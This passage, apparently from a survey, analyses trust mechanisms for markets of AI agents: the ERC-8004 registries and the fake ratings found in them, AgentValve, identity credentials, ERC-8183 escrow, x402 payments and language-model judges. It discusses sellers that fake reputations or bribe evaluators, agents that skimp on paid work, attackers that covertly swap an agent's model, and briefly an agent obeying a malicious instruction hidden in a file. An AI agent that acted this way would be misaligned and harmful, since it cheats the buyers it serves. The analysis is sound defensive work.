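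A common identifier reduces privacy by linking activities that were previously separate. A competitor could see that the firm buying market data is also hiring data cleaners and negotiating with a new supplier. Kalu and colleagues expect some people to contribute less to open-source projects if a system scores their behaviour, and would limit scoring to projects where security matters most. They also propose that contributors choose whether to share their data, see exactly what a project will receive and disclose only aggregated or pseudonymous figures.

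Friedman and Resnick's sealed-envelope method is a partial solution, because it hides who is behind a name and keeps an operator's activities in different markets from being linked. But a buyer whose losses exceed the deposit would still need some way to find out whom to sue.

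## Identity and reputation registries for agents

An operator can already give its agent a public name and collect ratings for it while remaining anonymous. The registries for this follow *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) designed it to extend Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find and message one another but is meant for agents that already trust each other. The first registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and registries on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, followed within days.

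### What the registries store

The standard has three registries, each run by a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain.

| Registry | What it stores | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for the agent, the address that owns it and a link to a file describing its services | Anyone can register an agent, but only the owner or an address the owner has authorised can change the entry |
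| Reputation | Numerical scores with up to two labels each, such as "uptime" | Any address except the agent's owner and the addresses the owner has authorised |
| Validation | Verdicts from independent checks of the agent's work | Validators, for example a service that repeats the job |

Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the three blockchains by May 2026, so buyers could judge agents only by their names and ratings.

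An agent selling data cleaning would register, receive a number and publish a file with the address where buyers can reach it. A buyer that gets badly cleaned data can give the agent a score of 0 and link to its evidence. The buyer can withdraw the score later, but the ledger still shows it, and anyone can attach a reply. In the August 2025 draft, a seller had to authorise each buyer before the buyer could leave feedback. The deployed version doesn't require this, and a reviewer need not have dealt with the agent.

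De Rossi and colleagues intended the raw ratings as input for specialised services that would turn them into scores, not as a sufficient basis for deciding whom to trust. They expected buyers to demand stronger checks for a medical diagnosis than for a pizza order.

### Why the token does not identify a seller

Each identity is a token that its owner can sell or give away. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so they stay with the token when it changes hands. The registry identifies the owner only by a blockchain address, which anybody can create without giving a name. A buyer who wants compensation for a badly cleaned file can therefore find out which address holds the token, but not who should pay.

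A careless seller can buy an identity with a good record, as in Tadelis's model of firms' names. The sale is less hidden than in that model because transfers are recorded publicly on the blockchain. But an owner can also sell the identity without a recorded transfer by handing over the secret key to the address that holds it.

Published transfers are also hard to interpret. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, which looks the same on the ledger as a mass sale of names. The Olas platform keeps 605 tokens for separate services in one contract, so a single owner on the ledger can represent many sellers.

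The token does not identify the agent's software either. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the agent's signature does not cover the underlying language model, although an agent can behave very differently depending on the model it runs on.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Their main figures are as follows.

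| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
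| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

By these shares, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service, and a listed service may not work. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but more than half of the agents shared one description of a trading agent. The number of registrations, which *AgentValve* puts above 550,000 in October 2026, is therefore a poor guide to the number of sellers.

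The ratings are also hard to use. Reviewers choose their own labels and scales, and the contract accepts almost any number, so an average of the ratings has no clear meaning. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. On Base, hundreds of entries recorded revenue in dollars.

A single rating can also drastically change an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, for a total of about 155,000. One new rating of −155,000 would bring the average down to about zero.

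If the contract limited ratings to between 0 and 100, a cheat would sometimes need several ratings to raise an agent's average, but rarely many. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Among agents rated on this kind of scale, the median agent needed one such rating, and on each blockchain at least 68 per cent needed five or fewer.

Each rating costs only the network fee. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a rating.

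The standard advises against averaging all ratings and leaves buyers to choose whose ratings to count. But buyers usually don't know the reviewers either. The standard anticipates reputation systems for reviewers, which do not exist yet.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A few parties may secretly control many of the reviewer identities, which security researchers call Sybil identities. The contract rejects ratings from the address that owns the agent, but the owner can create a second address and submit ratings from there.

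A new address needs a little money for network fees before it can do anything, and the ledger shows where this money came from. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment to each reviewer back to its source. If address A made the first payment to B, and B made the first payment to C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They flagged the reviewers in these groups as coordinated.

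The method can miss real groups and can also link unrelated users. A cryptocurrency exchange pays many customers from the same address, so two strangers who withdrew money from it could look like one group, as could users whose first fees were paid by the same company. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but they do not describe a similar filter for exchanges or estimate how often the method errs.

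A careful cheat can also avoid detection by funding each address from a different source. Excluding smart contracts lets other cheats escape detection. On Base, one party used a contract to fund 80 reviewers, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of them then stopped making transactions.

Other patterns suggest that much of the flagged activity was coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, a single address funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73 per cent of these ratings were exactly 70. The exact share of coordinated reviewers is uncertain, but the ratings on that blockchain clearly came from very few sources.

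Reviewers also show little sign of having bought anything. On Base, 93.8 per cent of them had never sent a payment of the kind x402, a payment protocol for agents, relies on. Receipts attached to ratings do not help much, because nobody verifies them. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the Base ratings with receipts, and the same share of those without any evidence.

On Ethereum, ratings flagged as coordinated affected 81 per cent of the rated agents that had a valid file and listed a service, the ones a buyer could most plausibly hire. Where other ratings remained for comparison, the flagged ratings had raised these agents' scores by a median of 16 points. But on BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered scores by a median of 9 points.

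In the running example, reputation deters skimping only if bad work leads to a bad reputation at least 25 percentage points more often than careful work does. Ratings are unlikely to maintain that difference if anyone can submit them for a few cents or less without having hired the seller.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose first hiding names that have no working service and giving each label a fixed unit and range. Buyers would see a median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

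Every rating would also have to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. Reviewers would either post a stake, which they could lose in a dispute, or have their ratings weighted in proportion to what they had paid. The ban on rating one's own agent would extend to all addresses funded from the same source.

These changes would raise the cost of faking a reputation, though some would raise it only slightly. Rated agents average only two to seven ratings, depending on the blockchain, so a few fake ones can still shift the median. A seller can also pay itself from a second address and obtain a genuine receipt for little more than the fees. Grouping reviewers by source of funds would penalise some honest reviewers who use the same exchange. The researchers have not tested the proposals, and leave their effect on cheats who adapt for later work.

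### Limiting the loss without finding the fakes

*AgentValve*, a protocol published in October 2026, limits how much money honest buyers can lose to dishonest sellers, without trying to tell honest reviewers from fake ones. Agents extend trust to one another through links, each with a monetary limit. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of links from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity.

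Suppose agents A and C are honest, while B is dishonest and controls four other names, B1 to B4. Two links lead from the honest agents into B's group, each with a limit of 10. B can raise the limits between its own names to 1,000 or create thousands more names, but every payment from an honest buyer to the group still has to cross one of the two links.

All of B's names together can therefore put at most 20 at risk at any time. If honest buyers have already committed 8 over one link and 5 over the other, only 7 remains, whichever name B uses.

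When a buyer pays, the contract passes the money to the seller and reserves the same amount of capacity along the route. Positive feedback frees this capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, with a limit equal to the payment. Neutral feedback only frees the capacity. Negative feedback removes it permanently, so less money can reach a dishonest seller along that route in future.

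The designers tested a prototype of AgentValve on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They attached up to 10,000 fake identities to a dishonest group, and the amount at risk stayed at the limit set by the links into that group. Two simpler policies, which counted positive ratings or added up their reported value, allowed 10,000 times as much. The comparison favors AgentValve because those policies had no protection against fakes. AgentValve's limit follows mathematically from its design, so the test mainly confirms that the software enforces it.

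A dishonest buyer can also attack the network by paying honest sellers and then leaving false negative feedback to use up the links between honest agents. The protocol limits this damage by capping chain length. With a cap of six links, each unit that dishonest buyers have paid to honest agents can destroy at most five units of capacity between honest agents.

The protection also blocks honest purchases when agents have few links. Out of 100 sample requests on the network derived from Ethereum, 44 had no route with enough capacity, even with no limit on chain length. With at most six links per chain and four chains per payment, only 41 requests went through. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, 85 per cent of requests went through under the same limits.

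Approving a payment over a single direct link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, roughly one to four times the average machine payment of five cents that Jin and colleagues reported.

### Who starts the network

The designers assume that some agents, called TrustRoots, are honest, and these agents' links form the initial network. A new seller can buy a link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee, and the link's limit equals the fee. A cheat that pays 10 to enter can initially take at most 10 through that link, so the fee works like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

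However, somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, and the guarantee depends on their honesty. This makes the system less open than ERC-8004, where anyone can register without an existing reputation.

The guarantee also covers only the amount at risk at a given moment, so losses over time can exceed it. A seller that does several good jobs earns more capacity and can then exploit it. If a buyer leaves no feedback before the deadline, the contract treats the deal as neutral and frees the reserved capacity. A buyer who discovers weeks later that a customer file is full of errors may have missed the deadline, and the seller can take the same amount again. A longer deadline would give buyers more time but would tie up capacity for longer after honest deals.

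### Tying an agent to someone accountable

A buyer who loses money in either system still does not know whom to sue. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by combining four kinds of evidence about an agent.

| Evidence | What a buyer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic identifier | The agent controls the secret key that belongs to its name | Who owns the agent and which model it runs |
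| Delegation | A human principal authorised the agent, within set limits and for a set time | Whether the agent does good work |
| Model fingerprint | The registered model is the same as before | Whether the agent is running that model |
| Behavioural fingerprint | The agent's measured performance matches its earlier performance | Behaviour that the measurements do not cover |

Delegation matters most for paid commitment, and the fingerprints matter more for reputation.

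An agent can present such facts as credentials, which are digital statements that an issuer signs and others can verify. For example, an issuer might state that a firm has authorised an agent to sell data cleaning until the end of the year. The signature proves who issued the statement, but the buyer still has to decide whether to believe the issuer.

Ramil and colleagues are especially concerned about an attacker who registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then secretly replaces the agent's model. In an earlier framework by Huang and colleagues, an outside issuer vouches for the model's fingerprint, so an attacker who compromises the issuer can get the replacement approved. Ramil and colleagues therefore also check whether the agent behaves as they would expect the registered model to behave.

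Their design must rely heavily on that comparison because it does not use the special hardware that could help prove which program is running, and an operator that rents a closed model never holds the file needed to compute its fingerprint. Qin and colleagues' test of two companies' models showed that behaviour can also fail to reveal a replacement.

Simpler forms of identification are already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites so that sites can distinguish it from imitators. Google Cloud ties an agent's identity to the environment where the agent runs, which prevents a thief from using stolen credentials elsewhere. These methods make impersonation harder, but the ChatGPT agent's signature does not identify the customer who sent the agent.

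### Renewing credentials after a change

Experts from companies, universities and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 included traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials cover only certain actions and expire after a time, and the agent cannot pass them on.

Model developers have to signal material changes, such as further training or an upgrade in capability. Each such change triggers re-attestation, in which someone confirms that the claims about the agent still hold.

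Hu and colleagues recommend resetting an agent's record after every change, but re-attestation can be less drastic. Suppose an operator changes something once every ten periods on average, and one change in ten is material. If every change wipes the agent's record, u is 10 per cent, well above the 3.8 per cent at which a better reputation begins to make cheating more tempting in the earlier example. If only material changes can wipe the record, u is at most 1 per cent. But somebody has to decide which changes are material, and operators with good records have a reason to call every change minor.

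Some agents exist only for a single task, and issuing each a lasting credential is impractical. Short-lived credentials linked to the operator suit them better.

Official standards are at an early stage. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is examining how established identification and authorisation methods could apply to agents. Singapore's governance framework extends identity management to agents to establish who is accountable for each one.

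China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A Chinese national technical committee is developing standards for agent identity codes, registration and authentication. A central platform would make it much easier than ERC-8004 does to find out who is responsible for an agent, but an authority would control who can join.

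### The case for reputation in large-scale delegation

Reliable identities would allow much wider use of reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes trust and reputation as the foundation of scalable delegation, in which agents split up tasks and hire other agents to do the parts.

The case for reputation registries rests partly on the cost of checking. Negotiating terms, monitoring the work and verifying the result can cost a buyer more than a small job is worth. A seller's good record allows the buyer to check less. Suppose a full check of a cleaned file costs 0.5 and buyers check one file in ten, for an average of 0.05 per job. A seller that saves 1 by skimping is then caught only one time in ten, so compensation alone would deter it only if it had to pay more than 10 when caught, even if the agreement cost nothing to arrange.

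Now suppose that a seller that fails a check instead loses its next ten deals, each worth 3. The expected loss from skimping is a tenth of 30, or 3, and skimping saves only 1. The seller therefore earns more by working honestly, and nobody has to lock up 10 for a job worth 4.

The argument is stronger when agents form chains. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C and may not be able to monitor C's work. B can send A a signed report about C, but A needs a reason to trust B's checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's methods. A record of whether B's earlier reports were accurate could serve the same purpose.

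Reputation can also help where contracts are weak. Success may be a matter of taste, as with a logo, or hard to verify, as with open-ended research. Some faults, like the errors in the customer file, come to light only after the dispute period ends. For these cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the seller's rating retroactively, which gives the seller a reason to fix the problem even if it no longer owes any money.

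Under one proposal, buyers would not rely on a single score, because an agent could raise it by accepting only easy jobs. One alternative is a portfolio of signed credentials, each about a particular skill. Buyers would set their own threshold for each task. Agents with a low reputation would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a high one would work with minimal intervention.

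This case for reputation assumes a verifiable history. Almost none of the ERC-8004 ratings have one, so their poor state does not refute the case. Signatures alone would not provide such a history, because a seller's Sybil identities can sign credentials too. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this threat, along with false complaints from competitors. Although they advocate reputation, their design also includes escrow and stakes.

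Giving trusted agents more freedom is also risky because, in Gatta and colleagues' model, agents with thin margins can be most tempted to cheat when their reputation is at its best. Lighter oversight would make the cheating harder to notice. Buyers could still save on monitoring if the market capped the total amount at risk with each seller, as *AgentValve* does for groups of sellers.

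## Escrow, stakes and the judging of outcomes

A cap on the amount at risk limits a buyer's losses but does not recover them. In the theory of paid commitment, a cheat simply pays its victim the compensation δ, but in an open market of agents, someone has to hold that money before the work starts, and an evaluator has to decide who gets it.

### One job through ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form of escrow for Ethereum and similar blockchains. A smart contract holds the payment, and each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The proposal was published in February and was still a draft in late November.

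Take the earlier cash sale of the cleaned customer file, with a price of 2 for work that costs the seller 1. The job goes through five steps:

1. The buyer creates the job with a description, a deadline and the name of an evaluator.
2. The two sides settle the price, and the buyer pays 2 into the contract. From then on, the buyer cannot withdraw the money on its own.
3. The seller cleans the file and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint.
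4. The evaluator approves or rejects the work. Approval sends the 2 to the seller, minus any fees, and rejection returns it to the buyer.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

The outcome is final, because the standard has no procedure for disputes or appeals.

If the evaluator is always right, the seller earns 2 − 1 = 1 by working carefully and 0 by running the quick pass, so any price that makes careful work worthwhile is enough to deter skimping. The seller also knows the money exists. But if the evaluator goes offline, a careful seller does the work and isn't paid.

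### What a refund leaves uncovered

In this arrangement, the price serves as δ. A refund fully compensates the buyer only if the bad work did no other harm. Suppose the buyer uses the file at once and loses 6 on parcels sent to wrong addresses. A refund of 2 would not cover that loss, and the buyer would not get the refund at all if the evaluator had approved the file before the parcels came back.

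A stake can cover part of such losses because the seller deposits its own money on top of the buyer's payment. With a stake of 6, the contract could refund the price and also pay for the parcels. ERC-8183 does not require a stake, but it allows add-on contracts called hooks. In one of the draft's examples, a hook takes a deposit from the seller, and a marketplace could collect a stake the same way.

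In the design proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, the seller posts a stake before starting work. The work counts as accepted unless the buyer objects within a set period and posts a matching deposit, so the buyer's silence favours the seller, whereas under ERC-8183 it favours the buyer. If automatic checks cannot settle a dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the seller loses the stake.

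### Paying without escrow

Many agents pay with no protection of this kind. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, which lets software pay for something on the web as it requests it. For example, when an agent asks a server for a dataset, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A service called a facilitator checks the signature and the agent's balance, then settles the payment on a blockchain. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of x402 transactions at about 130 million by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since its peak in late 2025.

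The method removes the need for an account or a contract with each seller, which makes purchases of a few cents practical. In its basic form, however, it provides no δ. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) notes that payment is final, so a buyer that receives useless data has no claim to a refund.

Even delivery is uncertain, because checking a payment and settling it are separate steps. For *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the official x402 software on a private network. With the default settings, the seller did the work without getting paid in both cases where the payment failed after the initial check. Requiring payment first protected the seller, but the buyer paid and received nothing in both cases where the service failed. Newer versions of x402 also allow escrow, and Crapis and colleagues designed ERC-8183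 to work with this type of payment.

### Who pays for protection

The table matches four devices to the terms of the theory. Insurance and liability can replace deposits or add to them.

| Device | Arrangement cost ε | Who bears ε | Compensation δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Network, platform and evaluator fees | Both sides | The refunded price |
| Seller's stake | Income lost while the money is locked up | Seller | The slashed deposit |
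| Insurance | The premium | Whoever buys the policy | The insurer's payment to the victim |
| Operator liability | Drawing up terms and identifying the operator | Both sides | Damages |

Under ERC-8183, the buyer, the seller and the evaluator normally each pay the network fees for the transactions they send. Platform fees come out of the seller's payment, and only if the evaluator approves the work. Most of the cost therefore falls on honest deals. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the proposer pays ε even when its partner then cheats.

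Whether these fees are tolerable depends on the size of the job. A job takes at least five transactions: creating it, setting the price, funding it, submitting the work and approving it. We assume that each costs as much as submitting a rating, for which Xiong and colleagues found medians of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. We also assume a platform fee of 1 per cent, the rate in MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*, which documents one implementation. As in the running example, the work costs the seller half the price and is worth twice the price to the buyer.

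| | Purchase for 5 cents | Job for 200 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain from an honest deal | 7.5 cents | $300 |
| Escrow fees on Base | 1.4 cents | $2.01 |
| Escrow fees on Ethereum | 27.6 cents | $2.28 |

On Ethereum, escrow for the small purchase costs almost four times what the deal is worth. Escrow there makes sense only at prices above about 18 cents. On Base, the fees take about a fifth of the gain from the small purchase. For the large job, they are below 1 per cent of the gain on either network.

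The evaluator also charges a fee. Paying a person 20 dollars to check a sample of addresses is reasonable for the large job but not for the small one. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, the developers of one evaluator service report that they replaced a percentage fee with a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs. A percentage of 5 cents would hardly pay for an evaluation, but a fixed fee may be more than the price of the job. A buyer could instead put 100 small purchases from the same seller into one escrow. The fees on Ethereum would then be about 33 cents for a joint gain of 7.50 dollars.

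### The evaluator as the weak point

An ERC-8183 contract releases money whenever the evaluator approves, regardless of the work's quality. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with jobs to compute a document's digital fingerprint, which has only one correct value. They scripted evaluators to approve wrong answers, reject right ones or stay silent. The contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and for only 8 of the 16 correct ones. These figures show what the contract permits but don't measure how often real evaluators misbehave.

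The researchers then replaced the evaluator's opinion with a program that recomputed the answer. The contract no longer paid for wrong submissions, but it still failed to pay for half of the correct ones because only the evaluator could start the program. When the seller could start it too, the contract paid for all 16 correct submissions. A good evaluation method must therefore also let an honest seller use it before the deadline.

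An evaluator can be dishonest as well as absent. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes sellers that bribe evaluators, run the evaluator themselves or fill the pool of candidate evaluators with Sybil identities. The reference code for ERC-8183 can also bias evaluators toward approval, because if a marketplace pays them a percentage of the price, they receive it only when they approve the work.

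The table compares six ways to judge a job.

| Who or what decides | Cost | Error | Openness to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | No outside fee | Knows what it wanted, but gains by rejecting good work | Needs no accomplice to cheat |
| A third party | One fee per job | Varies widely | A bribe or a hidden owner is enough |
| A panel with stakes | Several fees and deposits | Lower if members err independently | A bribe must outweigh several deposits |
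| Re-execution | The computation again | Almost none for exact tasks | None if the contract runs the check itself |
| Hardware attestation | Special hardware and some delay | Confirms the program, not the quality of the result | Depends on the hardware maker and its keys |
| Cryptographic proof | Often a lot of computing | Negligible for the property proved | Little, once both sides agree on the property |

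A client that acts as evaluator can keep the cleaned file, reject it and take the refund. A buyer who pays after seeing the goods faces the same temptation. One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion asked why a satisfied client cannot release the payment itself, which would be faster and more private. A client that could approve work but not reject it would save the evaluator's fee on uncontested jobs without gaining any power to cheat.

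### What it costs to bribe a panel

An evaluator without a deposit risks only its future business, so a seller can bribe it for whatever that business is worth. That is close to nothing if the evaluator has just created its identity. Supporters of staked evaluators in the *ERC-8183* discussion propose requiring a minimum deposit and a waiting period, and assigning evaluators partly at random so that a client cannot choose an accomplice.

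Sun and colleagues work out how large the deposits need to be. Suppose approval takes t votes, each panel member deposits B, and a member who approves bad work loses the deposit with probability p. Buying a false approval then costs at least tpB on average. To deter a seller who would gain g, the deposit has to exceed

B > g/(tp).

If a panel of three judges the 200-dollar job by majority vote, and members lose their deposits for half of their false votes, each member must deposit more than 200 dollars. If they lose their deposits for only one false vote in ten, each must deposit more than 1,000 dollars. The panel would then lock up more than 3,000 dollars to protect a payment of 200. It could reuse the same deposits for one job after another, but not for several jobs at once.

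The formula assumes someone can later establish which votes were false. It also assumes that panel members don't make the same honest mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

### How well language models judge

Sun and colleagues had 14 language models grade 120 chatbot answers that people had already scored for helpfulness. Of these answers, 48 were good enough to deserve payment and 72 were not. The table shows the results for four Qwen models. Its last column, calculated from these results, gives the lowest price at which careful work is more profitable than the quick pass when careful work costs 1.

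| Judge | Bad answers approved | Good answers not approved | Price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 25 of 48 | 3.9 |

As with other imperfect evaluators, the seller's incentive depends on the difference between the chance p that the judge rejects bad work and the chance f that it rejects good work. Here careful work pays the seller better if (p − f) times the price exceeds 1. At the running example's price of 2, none of these judges would make careful work pay better. The strictest judge does no better than Qwen3.5 4B because it rejects so much good work.

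These are judgements of helpfulness, on which people also disagree. Half-finished data cleaning may be easier to recognise, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the results show why a judge's strictness alone is a poor guide to how well it deters cheating.

Adding judges did not reliably reduce the number of bad answers approved. Qwen3.5 9B and a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, both gave usable verdicts on 62 of the bad answers. Qwen approved 17 of these, and Gemma approved all of those too. Adding a third, more lenient model and deciding by majority doubled the number approved to 34. Requiring all three models to approve an answer lowered the number to 13, but left more good answers unpaid.

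Adding judges helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.3, the average of seven votes is only as reliable as that of 2.5 independent ones. With a hundred judges, the figure rises only to 3.3. A panel of differently built judges is therefore more useful than a large panel of similar ones. Tomašev and colleagues also mention schemes that reward judges for voting with the majority, but these would reward judges for sharing the majority's mistakes.

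Some errors came from missing verdicts rather than poor judgement. One model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, mostly because it reached its output limit before finishing. Under ERC-8183, the seller would not be paid in those cases. Across all judges and panels, a more tolerant way of reading the models' scores turned 91 missed deadlines into 67 payments and 24 rejections, but 40 of those payments were for answers that people had rated as inadequate.

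### Checkable work and matters of opinion

A market doesn't need a judge for work that can be checked against an exact standard. The simplest check is to re-execute the work, but computing on a blockchain is expensive. In Sun and colleagues' tests, recomputing a document's fingerprint took 3 to 21 times as much computation as an ordinary approval. On Base, at the fees assumed above, escrow with such a check would cost 2 to 6.8 cents of the 7.5-cent gain on the small purchase.

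Hardware attestation moves the work off the blockchain. A protected part of a processor runs an agreed program and signs a statement that this program produced the result. Buyers have to trust the manufacturer, and a security flaw can delay or block the statements. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone confirm that a computation was correct without seeing the data, which would suit a confidential customer file. It does not require trusted hardware, but producing it can take a lot of computing.

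Both methods can only verify conditions that someone has written as a program. For the customer file, a program can confirm that every required field is filled and that each postcode exists, but it cannot easily decide whether two entries for "J. Smith" refer to the same person. The quick pass might satisfy a weak test, and even a perfect proof that it did would be of no use to the buyer.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a job until each part has a suitable check. The contract could then release part of the price when the file passes the automatic tests, and the rest after someone examines a sample of merged records. Work judged by taste, such as a logo, cannot be divided this way. The formula for panel deposits also fails for such work, because if nobody can show that a vote was wrong, p is zero and no deposit is large enough. The buyer can rely on the seller's reputation and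 also pay in small instalments.

Even when work can be checked, an honest seller could lose its payment because of a formatting error. Sun and colleagues gave eight fingerprinting tasks to each of eight models. The models' tools produced the right result all 64 times, but only 55 of the final answers had the required format.

### Objections to deposits

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, warn that high stakes favour rich operators and could concentrate the market. Locking up a 200-dollar stake on a week-long job costs only 19 cents in interest at 5 per cent a year, but the operator must have the 200 dollars to begin with. A student may not have that much to spare, and a firm that runs 1,000 such jobs at once needs 200,000 dollars.

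They propose starting with small deposits and requiring larger ones as the possible harm increases. A good record can also replace much of a deposit, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, but newcomers have no record. Tomašev and colleagues fear that safety could become a luxury good if only wealthy users can afford strong verification. They call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone but do not settle who would pay for it.

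Wrongful findings are a more serious objection, because a larger stake increases the seller's loss from each one. Suppose Qwen3.5 9B judges the data-cleaning job, and the seller adds a stake of 1 to the price of 2. The quick pass now earns less than careful work, as intended. But the judge rejects 40 per cent of good work, and the seller forfeits its stake each time. A careful seller therefore loses 0.19 per job on average, so honest sellers would leave. With a price of 2.5 and a stake of 0.5, a careful seller earns 0.31 and a careless one 0.29, but the buyer pays more because of the judge's mistakes.

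Hu and Rong see a dilemma in deciding what to punish. If sellers lose their stakes only for deliberate cheating, negligent sellers keep theirs even when they cause harm, but punishing accidents too may drive honest agents away. They recommend that the parties agree on clear rules beforehand and have a right of appeal, which ERC-8183 does not provide. Deposits also fail to deter someone who is willing to lose the money in order to do damage.

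Insurance spreads accidental losses over many jobs, and Hu and Rong suggest pools that insure agents' performance. If one 200-dollar job in 20 fails, covering the refunds costs at least 10 dollars per job. A seller with the same failure rate who staked 200 dollars on each job would also lose 10 dollars per job on average, but an insured seller does not need to have the 200 dollars at hand. However, full cover removes the seller's reason to be careful. An insurer can restore it by charging more after each claim or making the seller bear part of the loss, provided the seller's operator cannot return as a new customer. Insurance therefore works best when added to escrow, where the refund deters skimping and the policy pays for accidents such as misdirected parcels.

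Operator liability requires no locked money and can cover losses far larger than any deposit. For long chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for what its subcontractors do or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. A buyer would then have one party to claim from.

Liability depends on being able to identify and reach the operator, and a lawsuit over 200 dollars is rarely worthwhile. Liability can replace deposits between established firms with large contracts, but it is mostly a last resort for strangers trading small jobs.

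### Use and losses in 2026

Escrow for agents exists, but mostly on a small scale. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that sells blockchain services, BNB Chain released the first live version of ERC-8183 before the standard was final. Virtuals Protocol, the standard's main backer, brought its own version to the Arbitrum network on 24 March 2026. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), an August survey, found that most work on staking, insurance and automatic settlement still consisted of proposals, local protocols and single prototypes. CryptoSlate reported that no method of backing an evaluator's verdict had become a settled standard.

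Sun and colleagues reviewed 12 systems and standards for agent commerce, and none fully ensured that only satisfactory work gets accepted. Seven ensured this in part or under extra assumptions, and five did not ensure it at all.

There are no reliable figures on disputes and losses, and they would be hard to get from the blockchain. ERC-8183 has only approvals, rejections and expired deadlines, so there are no disputes to count. Sun and colleagues prove that an approved job can leave the same record whether the work was good or bad, unless the record includes evidence about the work itself. Ratings do not provide the missing information either. Of the 219 feedback documents from the ERC-8004 registry that the researchers could read, two referred to a payment, and neither identified the work the buyer had paid for. Nobody can therefore say how often evaluators have approved bad work, or whether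 escrow has reduced buyers' losses.

### Matching protection to the value at risk

Since every device fails somewhere, Hu and Rong argue for combining them. They distinguish six grounds on which one agent can trust another.

| Ground for trust | Example for a data cleaner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential naming the firm that runs the agent | The issuer may be careless or the credential out of date |
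| Claim | The agent's own profile offers address correction | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that no duplicates remain | Covers only what a program can specify |
| Stake | A deposit that the seller loses for bad work | Needs a fair finding of fault |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Fake ratings, resets and late betrayal |
| Constraint | The agent sees no bank details and cannot send emails | May prevent useful work too |

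Constraint is the only one of the six that works without predicting or influencing what the agent tries to do. It also protects against an honest seller that follows a malicious instruction hidden in the customer file, which a deposit would not prevent.

Hu and Rong divide tasks into four levels by the harm they could do. For the lowest level, such as reading public data, claims and available credentials are enough. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions, a refundable deposit and a modest reputation. Tasks with serious consequences need proofs or several independent checks, along with stakes or insurance large enough to cover the worst case. Critical tasks also need human approval and an organisation that accepts liability.

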